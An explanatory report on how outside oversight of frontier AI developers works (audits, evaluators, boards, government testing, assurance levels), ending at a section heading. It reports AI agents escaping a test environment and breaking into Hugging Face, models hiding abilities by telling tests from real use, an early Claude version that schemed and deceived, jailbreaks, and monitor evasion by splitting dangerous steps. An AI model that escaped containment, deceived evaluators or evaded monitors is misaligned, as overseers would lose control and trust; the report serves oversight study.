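# Independent oversight of AI developers and limits on AI capabilities: how the institutions are designed and how well they work

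## What are independent oversight and capability limits?

Independent oversight of AI developers means that people outside an AI company check what the company builds and how it manages the risks. Any board, evaluator, auditor, institute or regulator that does this checking is an oversight body. A capability limit is a restriction on what a company trains a model to do, on who may use the model, or on whether the company trains or releases it at all. Limits depend on oversight because nobody can enforce a limit on a model that only its maker has examined. Oversight, in turn, changes little unless someone has the power to act on the findings.

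Independent oversight and capability limits matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. The frontier moves, so a model that led the field two years ago may now be ordinary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. The company that trains a frontier model is its developer. A firm that builds a homework app on another company's model is not a developer in this sense.

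### What outsiders can see

Developers publish reports on their models, but these disclose too little for outsiders to rely on them for oversight. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may come from revised questions and newly added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, but some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Overall, the 13 companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, how people use the models and what effects that use has.

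More disclosure would help only up to a point. Some details should stay secret, because a full account of a model's safeguards would help anyone who wants to get around them. Brundage and colleagues also note that readers of a published test result often cannot tell under what conditions the company ran the test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad finding.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company whether or not the public gets it, is even harder to see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a public product generates user complaints, press coverage and outside research, while internal use does not. The internal version may also have fewer restrictions. Companies often run "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model run code on company servers or start new training runs. *What Should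 Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. The models that do most to shape the next generation may therefore be ones that no outsider has tried.

### Who does the checking

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might set a model to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets. An audit is a check by an outside party of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information, much as a hygiene inspector checks a restaurant's fridge temperature log against the food code. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts a company's internal reviews as audits.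 Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels, which are grades for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck separates producing facts from judging evidence, and suspects that outsiders will produce only a small share of the facts needed to judge risk. If so, auditors will mostly assess material that the company supplied, so it matters a great deal who chooses the auditors and who pays them.

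A company can review its own AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents the industry's case for making internal review central, which is that internal teams know their own systems deeply and that outside assessment can complement their work but does not replace it. That seems fair, but the company running the review also wants to ship the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

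The company can also pick and pay an outside reviewer, as a house seller might hire a surveyor. Even a scrupulous surveyor may want to be hired again. That incentive is absent when the company neither picks nor pays the reviewer, as when a city sends its own inspector to a restaurant.

The standard labels for these arrangements are confusing because papers define them differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a "second-party" audit as one by a contractor of the developer, and a "third-party" audit as one by an organisation with no contract with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses "second party" for a customer, or someone the customer hires, and "third party" for an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit. Its example of a third-party audit is a human rights assessment for which Facebook itself engaged the assessor. Readers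 therefore can't infer much about a reviewer's independence from a headline about "third-party review".

The organisation that pays for a test can also be different from the one that chooses the tester. Philanthropy funds part of the outside testing of frontier models, but these testers still need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their outside reviews, and both have sought significant control over what the reviewers can publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Testers that developers do not choose can still be exposed to political influence. Officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is one such tester, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

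### Where a limit can bite

Many capability limits begin as a developer's own promise. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets out in advance which capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the testing organisation METR, covers twelve such frameworks. Their triggers are abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

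Limits set by a framework or a law can apply to a model's training, its abilities, access to it, and its release.

A limit on training either prevents a developer from building a model or sets conditions the developer must meet while building it. Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey include conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, even if the company doesn't plan to deploy it.

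Regulators often decide which models a rule covers by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Computation is counted in floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. AI21 Labs, for example, once published a training figure of 6 × 10²³ operations. Training computation is only a rough guide to danger, but it is easy to measure, which is much the same reason some countries license motorcyclists by engine size. It has become a rougher guide over time, and Brundage and colleagues warn against relying on the computation in a model's initial training, because developers now gain more from later rounds of training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

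Limits on abilities change the model itself. A developer might leave certain virology papers out of the training data, or train the model to refuse questions about pathogens. Refusal training is the weaker measure because the model may still contain the knowledge, and users can sometimes extract it with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to bypass the safeguards.

Access limits restrict who may use a model without changing the model itself. For example, a developer might offer a strong hacking model only to vetted security firms. This works only while the developer keeps control of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's approval, and a developer that posts them for download permanently gives up control over access. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of the weights.

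Release limits govern whether and when the public gets a model. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. A developer can keep using a model internally during such a delay.

Choosing when to apply a limit involves a trade-off. Before training, nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do, so a limit may block something harmless. By release, the developer has test results, but staff may already depend on the model and someone could steal it.

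All four kinds of limit can be used for prevention, which means action before harm occurs, such as testing, licensing or withholding a model. Correction means action after harm, such as patches, recalls, fines or lawsuits.

### From access to enforcement

Outside checks and limits can protect people only if someone outside the company gets access, finds a problem and reports it. Someone with authority must then decide what to do, and someone must enforce that decision.

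To illustrate this dependence, suppose a developer called Norvale has trained a model that can take over a water utility's pump controls, and nobody at Norvale knows it yet.

| Link | If it holds | If it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Norvale gives an outside tester the unreleased model with its filters off | The tester gets only a filtered version, which refuses every question about water systems |
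| Finding | The tester watches the model take over a simulated pumping station | The tester has three days, tries the wrong approach and records no problem |
| Report | The regulator receives the finding in full | The contract lets Norvale edit the report, and the page on pumps disappears |
| Decision | The regulator orders Norvale to hold the release until it has fixed the flaw | The regulator reads the page but has no power over releases |
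| Enforcement | Inspectors confirm the hold, and a breach would cost Norvale its licence | Norvale releases the model anyway and pays a fine smaller than a day's sales |

If any one of the five links fails, the dangerous model reaches the public, even if the other four work. A search that misses the danger may even leave people worse off than no search, because Norvale can then advertise a clean report.

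If each of the five links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real links are not independent, since a developer that resists access will probably resist publication too. The figure only illustrates how the overall odds can be poor even when each link usually holds.

The person with authority can be someone other than a government official. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which British and American government institutes found safety issues that the developers then fixed. The developers themselves decided to make those fixes, an arrangement that lasts only as long as they agree with the testers. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a developer that expects an outside review may build better safeguards earlier, in which case even an imperfect chain helps.

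In practice, oversight has had problems at every stage, including auditors' access to information. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that all of them gave auditors some way to get confidential information, while AI had no equivalent. Access to frontier models still often depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

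Problems have become harder to find because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues, who report this change, say a dangerous ability could therefore stay hidden until after release. Trump administration officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story that cited unnamed sources.

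In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

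Even a full and accurate report can have no effect, because, as Raji and colleagues warn, audited companies may ignore the results. Legal powers to act may also not cover the stage at which a risk arises. Kwon and Casper examined the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in the US in 2025, which lists loss of control over AI systems among the dangers to assess. Its enforcement provisions apply only once a developer releases a system outside the company.

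## Which bodies check AI developers, and what can each of them do?

Most of the bodies that check AI developers can examine their work and give advice, but they cannot stop a release. A committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit parent has the clearest power to halt one. The six METR researchers now based at Anthropic, at the company's invitation, probably see more of a developer's internal work than any other outsiders. Government institutes in Britain and the US test the models that developers choose to share. A United Nations panel works from published research.

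| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | May it publish? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI | Briefings on the safety tests of major models | No known public reports | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Trustees receive pay for their time and hold no shares | Advance notice of some board actions | Not stated | Only by changing the board |
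| METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic invites it | Donors, including the UK government's institute | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Yes, after Anthropic's redactions | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK government | Models that developers agree to share | Yes | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US Commerce Department | US government | Models that developers agree to share | Officials reportedly paused its public reports | No |
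| US testing framework of June 2026 | Federal agencies named in a presidential order | US government | Models that developers submit, up to 30 days early | Its benchmarks are classified | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN General Assembly | United Nations | Published research | Yes | No |

### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

A board of directors has the most direct control over a company because it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. After the dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him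 left the board.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to do what they did, and their formal power looked total. It lasted less than a week because they couldn't run the company without its staff.

In 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, and later that year made it an independent committee of the board. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and that either the committee or the full board could delay a release.

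In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. The original plan would have taken away all the oversight powers of OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025). Talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the states' chief legal officers, led OpenAI to drop that plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the nonprofit keeps control of the new company.

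OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company in two ways. It holds a special class of shares that lets it alone appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee, now a committee of the nonprofit's board, can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release. The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions.

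The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This account comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public but count the testimony in OpenAI's favour. The names of the delayed models and the length of the delays are not public, and if the two delays lasted only a few days, they would be weak evidence that the committee is strong.

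Not For Private Gain also found reasons to doubt that the committee can do its job. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the company must supply the nonprofit with people and resources for free. A few part-time directors without staff will find it hard to question a safety case prepared by a large technical team.

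As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the people supervising the company were mostly the people running it. Delaware requires that at least two directors sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). About a month before that deadline, OpenAI had not named a second. The two directors it had added joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

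The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why the scope of the committee's power matters. It happened during testing, so a veto over releases would not have applied. The committee's approval right may well be wider than that, since it covers the company's actions on safety and security. But OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions need the committee's approval, and it is not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier containment failures.

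The two attorneys general are also a kind of oversight body, and unlike the committee, they are outside OpenAI. They meet regularly with its leaders, and they must receive notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. They can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. However, these terms concern how OpenAI governs itself and don't give the attorneys general access to models for testing.

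### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose directors. It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its trustees pursue the company's own stated aim of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, whereas trustees of an ordinary trust look after particular beneficiaries, such as someone's grandchildren. Anthropic's trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business.

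Anthropic designed the Trust to have five members with no financial stake in the company. The Trust's power to choose directors was to grow until it could choose most of the board. Anthropic announced that the Trust reached this point when Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined the board. On paper, the Trust could now appoint a majority of directors who would hold back a model or replace the chief executive.

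Anthropic's trustees choose directors and advise the board and the company's leaders, but the powers Anthropic has described do not include a direct veto over a model. The only uses of the Trust's power that Anthropic has announced are appointments, so it is hard to judge how the trustees would act in a dispute. By contrast, OpenAI's committee has made two formal requests for delay.

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined, Anthropic listed four trustees including him, one fewer than the five in the original design. The announcement summed up their experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. That list does not include AI safety, the first field of expertise named for the trustees in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document the company filed before selling shares to the public.

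Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale and an accompanying private placement. The buyers included its suppliers Google and Broadcom. The share structure keeps these investors from outvoting the Trust, which elects and removes a majority of the directors through its own class of shares. A single share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on the remaining directors and other general matters, so outside investors cannot outvote the founders on these.

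The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. If that is right, the Trust is a stronger check on future managers than on the present ones. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

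Such an override has some merit, because four or five trustees who answer to nobody could make a terrible decision, and somebody should be able to correct it. But the events of 2023 at OpenAI suggest that employees may side with a popular chief executive against a safety-minded board. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way, whereas Anthropic's would have a formal vote.

### Evaluators who work by agreement

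Boards depend heavily on what managers tell them. Outside evaluators can investigate directly, but only as far as their agreement with the developer allows.

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Its access has grown through a series of negotiated reviews. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, METR saw an unredacted draft of the company's internal critique and sample data from its tests. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind the report's argument, but could not publish the answers. The checklist was a sensible way to deal with partial access, since a reviewer who can't inspect everything can at least get the company to commit itself in writing.

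Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger that AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. The terms let a participating company drop out silently. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, but it also means readers can't be sure whether such a report omits a company that would have looked bad.

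These agreements leave room for open disagreement. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and published its view that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR could not make Anthropic change anything, but anyone could read the judgment of an expert reviewer with inside information.

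The arrangement became much closer in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

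Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified. These terms appear in a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

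Redaction still limited the first big publication after that announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a real concern, and because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers at least know that something is missing. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and readers cannot weigh it themselves.

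METR published a related assessment on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. An evaluator can therefore publicly disagree with a company about whether it has reached its own threshold, but the company decides what to do next.

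METR depends little on AI companies for money. It relies on donations, accepts no funding from these companies, and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute is among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's website names 25 technical staff, so few people are available to do this work at several developers at once.

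Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges seems right about authority in that Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners home. But Gyges goes too far in dismissing the check altogether. Throwing METR out after an unwelcome finding would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation, and METR has already published unwelcome findings. The size of that damage is unknown because no developer has yet suffered it.

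Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, can also advise developers but cannot block a release. It advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because that version schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic released a later version in May 2025 and said it had largely fixed the problem. The public knows about Apollo's advice because Anthropic included it in its own report on the model. An evaluator whose findings appear mainly in the developer's report depends on the developer to disclose them candidly, even if no contract restricts what the evaluator can publish.

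### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. The British government appoints and funds it. But no statute requires developers to submit their models to it, so Anthropic could decline to submit its latest one in September 2026.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Biden administration started this testing,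 and the Trump administration continued it under a new name.

Government testers have access to secret information that METR and Apollo lack. Officials who know how real attackers work, or which pathogens worry the military, can build tests that a nonprofit could not. But a government can also keep the results to itself, as the reported pause on CAISI's public reports illustrates, whereas METR has a contractual right to publish.

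Voluntary access is common even where the law gives officials more power. The European Commission, whose AI Office has legal powers over developers, agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed the deal on 1 June 2026, about two months after the model's launch and one day before the US government set out its own new route to access.

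### The US testing framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that sets up a voluntary process for testing models before release. Taft, a law firm, summarises the main steps in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving early access to "trusted partners", organisations that the government and the developer choose together.

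Several accounts of the order describe the 30 days as running up to the public release. Taft reads the period as ending earlier, when the first trusted partners get the model. The difference matters for security because a model is harder to contain once a few dozen partners have it than when only its developer does.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies 60 days to act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, runs the classified benchmarks. The order brings intelligence agencies into the process and gives it a presidential mandate. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment, but that overlooks CAISI's earlier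 agreements.

The framework's threshold depends on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might fall outside it. CAISI's separate agreements would have to cover that model. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply with the wording. Mondaq reports that an earlier plan had contemplated a 90-day review. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump pulled one version of the order over concerns that it could hinder US competitiveness.

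The order also rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models and said that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. So if the government's testers found that a model could shut down a hospital network, the order itself would give them no way to block its release.

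Mondaq suggests that participation could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which fits this view. Informal pressure can work faster than a statute, but it can also be arbitrary, because a developer has no published standard to meet and no ruling to appeal.

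PPC Land compares Trump's order with a mandatory Biden-era requirement that he revoked on returning to office in January 2025. Biden's order made developers of the largest models report their own safety test results to the government, while Trump's invites them to let the government run tests itself. Companies can avoid this examination by declining to take part, but those that do take part could be examined more closely than the old rule required.

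### Scientific panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appoints the panel's 40 experts on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and they serve in a personal capacity. The panel's job is to assess existing research and produce a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The nearest model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also reviews published research and does not carry out inspections.

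The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues produce, works in much the same way. Such panels can give governments that distrust one another an agreed account of the evidence to argue from. They are also hard for any one developer to influence, because they need nothing from it.

The AI panel has no right to enter a developer's offices or query an unreleased model, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. The panel depends on what developers, evaluators and government institutes publish, so its evidence lacks anything they redact.

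## How is an audit of an AI developer carried out?

There is no settled procedure for auditing an AI developer. The fullest proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, a group of 48 from testing organisations, universities and think tanks. The lead author, Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit in January 2026 to promote such audits, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). He describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that plans some pilots but does not aim to become the auditor itself.

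An auditor can judge a company against its own safety framework, the law or good industry practice. Checking only the company's claims would reward vagueness, because a company that merely claims to have thought about safety leaves almost nothing to check.

Norvale, the invented developer from the water-pump example, runs a monitor, a program that watches what its AI agents do and blocks dangerous actions. The company states that the monitor covered all internal use of its newest model from January to June. An outsider can't check that claim just by testing the model, because it concerns what happened inside the company over those six months.

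### What the auditor examines

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk. Misuse is deliberate harm by users, such as a cyberattack. Unintended behaviour ranges from an agent that deletes important files to one that its developer can no longer control. Information security covers sabotage and theft, including theft of a model's weights. The fourth, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms that arise from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

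They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The list covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or that did not cause very significant harm. This is some evidence that the list is complete, but past incidents can't show whether it misses a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet. The list deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills as they hand tasks over to AI, which are hard to trace to any one company's conduct.

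Current testing mostly looks at single models, whereas the proposal makes the whole company the thing to audit. An auditor who examines only one part can reach a true finding that misleads people about the rest, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Norvale's monitor could give rise to several:

- The auditor confirms that the monitor runs on the coding agent most staff use, but a research team works with an earlier version of the model that has no monitor.
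- The monitor runs properly during the audit, and an engineer makes it less sensitive the week after.
- The monitor blocks every action that looks dangerous, but an agent splits a dangerous job into harmless-looking steps.
- The monitor works everywhere at Norvale, but thieves copy the weights from a poorly guarded server and run the model without it.

The theft is not far-fetched, since at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

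The auditor therefore examines the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its management. Hardware matters because even an undeclared model has to run on chips somewhere. The auditor also needs to understand the company's management, because how far to trust a document depends on who wrote it and under what pressure. A review this broad could easily become shallow. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits will often be narrower, and ask auditors to state what they are assuming about the rest of the company.

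### The four assurance levels

An auditor with more access and time can say more about Norvale's monitor. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; the reasoning the model writes out; a few internal documents; some key staff | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model |
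| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs and training data; computing records; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring equipment works, nobody has tampered with the hardware, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
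| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, chips to take apart and unannounced inspections | That long-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat |

At AAL-1, the auditor would read Norvale's description of the monitor, question the staff who run it and perhaps try to get an agent past it. After three weeks, the auditor could report finding no sign that the claim was false. This would fall well short of confirming the claim, since Norvale's documents might not match what its engineers do. Brundage and colleagues call this level the peak of current practice and count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer.

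An AAL-2 auditor could compare a sample of the monitor's logs with records of who used the model, and conclude that the monitor ran on every session in the sample. This would expose sloppiness and cherry-picked evidence, but probably not a secret project that left no trace in the records. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and thought it achievable by mid-2026, given investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods. The closest public example is probably the METR team that has worked inside Anthropic since October, although METR focuses on the risks from AI agents rather than the whole company.

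With AAL-3 access, an auditor could account for nearly all of Norvale's computing and conclude that the monitor had missed no internal use above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant to make that conclusion hold even if Norvale's managers were determined to cheat and well funded. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word.

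### What the top two levels still lack

Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

The hardest problem is that an auditor can study everything a company hands over and still not know what it kept back. At Norvale, one engineer could switch off the monitor with a small software change or carry the model weights out on a USB stick.

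One partial solution is compute accounting, which means comparing what a company's chips could have done with what the company says they did. If Norvale's records account for 97% of its computing capacity, any hidden project must fit into the other 3%. But the records have to be hard to forge, and the techniques for proving that a particular training run produced a particular model are immature. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, still need too much computation to be practical at this scale. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying employees who report concealment, which is much simpler.

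Auditors at these levels also need to learn quickly when something changes. A data diode, which lets information flow in only one direction, could send agreed facts out of a data centre without giving outsiders a way in. Researchers have some methods for detecting changed weights from a model's answers alone, but they have done little work on detecting changes to the software around a model, such as its filters or Norvale's monitor.

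### One audit from start to finish

Suppose Norvale hires an auditor to check its claim at AAL-2. The stages below follow the process that Brundage and colleagues propose, but the details are invented.

The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope. The contract has to define terms such as "all internal use", which could include contractors, automated jobs and older versions of the model. The auditor also writes down in advance what evidence would confirm or refute the claim, which makes it harder to change the standard later. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected, which matters because a company can keep an awkward subject out of an investigation by negotiating. OpenAI's agreement with the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in excluded the question of how the agents' behaviour arose during training,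 according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Norvale then gives the auditor usage records, the monitor's logs, a history of software changes and its incident reports. The auditor's staff read the most sensitive files at Norvale's offices, on Norvale's laptops, under a confidentiality agreement. If Norvale refuses a request without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about the missing material, as financial auditors already do.

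The auditor then draws a random sample of 5,000 sessions from the usage records and looks for each one in the monitor's logs. A sample drawn from the logs would not reveal sessions that the monitor missed. Sixty of the 5,000 sessions are missing from the logs, all from one research cluster. The auditor also asks an agent to attempt a forbidden but harmless action to check that the monitor blocks it, since a monitor that runs all day and blocks nothing would satisfy the wording of Norvale's claim.

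Interviews help explain the gap. An engineer says the research team switched the monitor off in March because it slowed their experiments, and that nobody told the safety staff. The auditor now has a second finding, about management: a team could disable a safeguard without anyone's approval.

Norvale sees a draft and can point out factual errors. It shows that 20 of the 60 sessions were hardware checks that never used the model, and the auditor removes them. Norvale also argues that research is not "internal use". The auditor rejects this because research counts as internal use under the contract, but records the objection so that readers of the full report can judge it. Brundage and colleagues propose that any dispute the two sides cannot settle go to arbitration while the rest of the audit continues.

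The final report states the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommended fixes. It concludes, with moderate assurance, that the monitor missed about 0.8% of the sampled sessions and that Norvale's claim was false. Norvale's board and senior executives receive the full text, and a regulator might too. The public gets a summary, which the auditor states is fair.

Brundage and colleagues would let a company fix problems before publication. People are safer if Norvale fixes the problem immediately, but a summary that mentions only the repaired system would lead readers to trust Norvale's next claim too much.

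### Why findings expire

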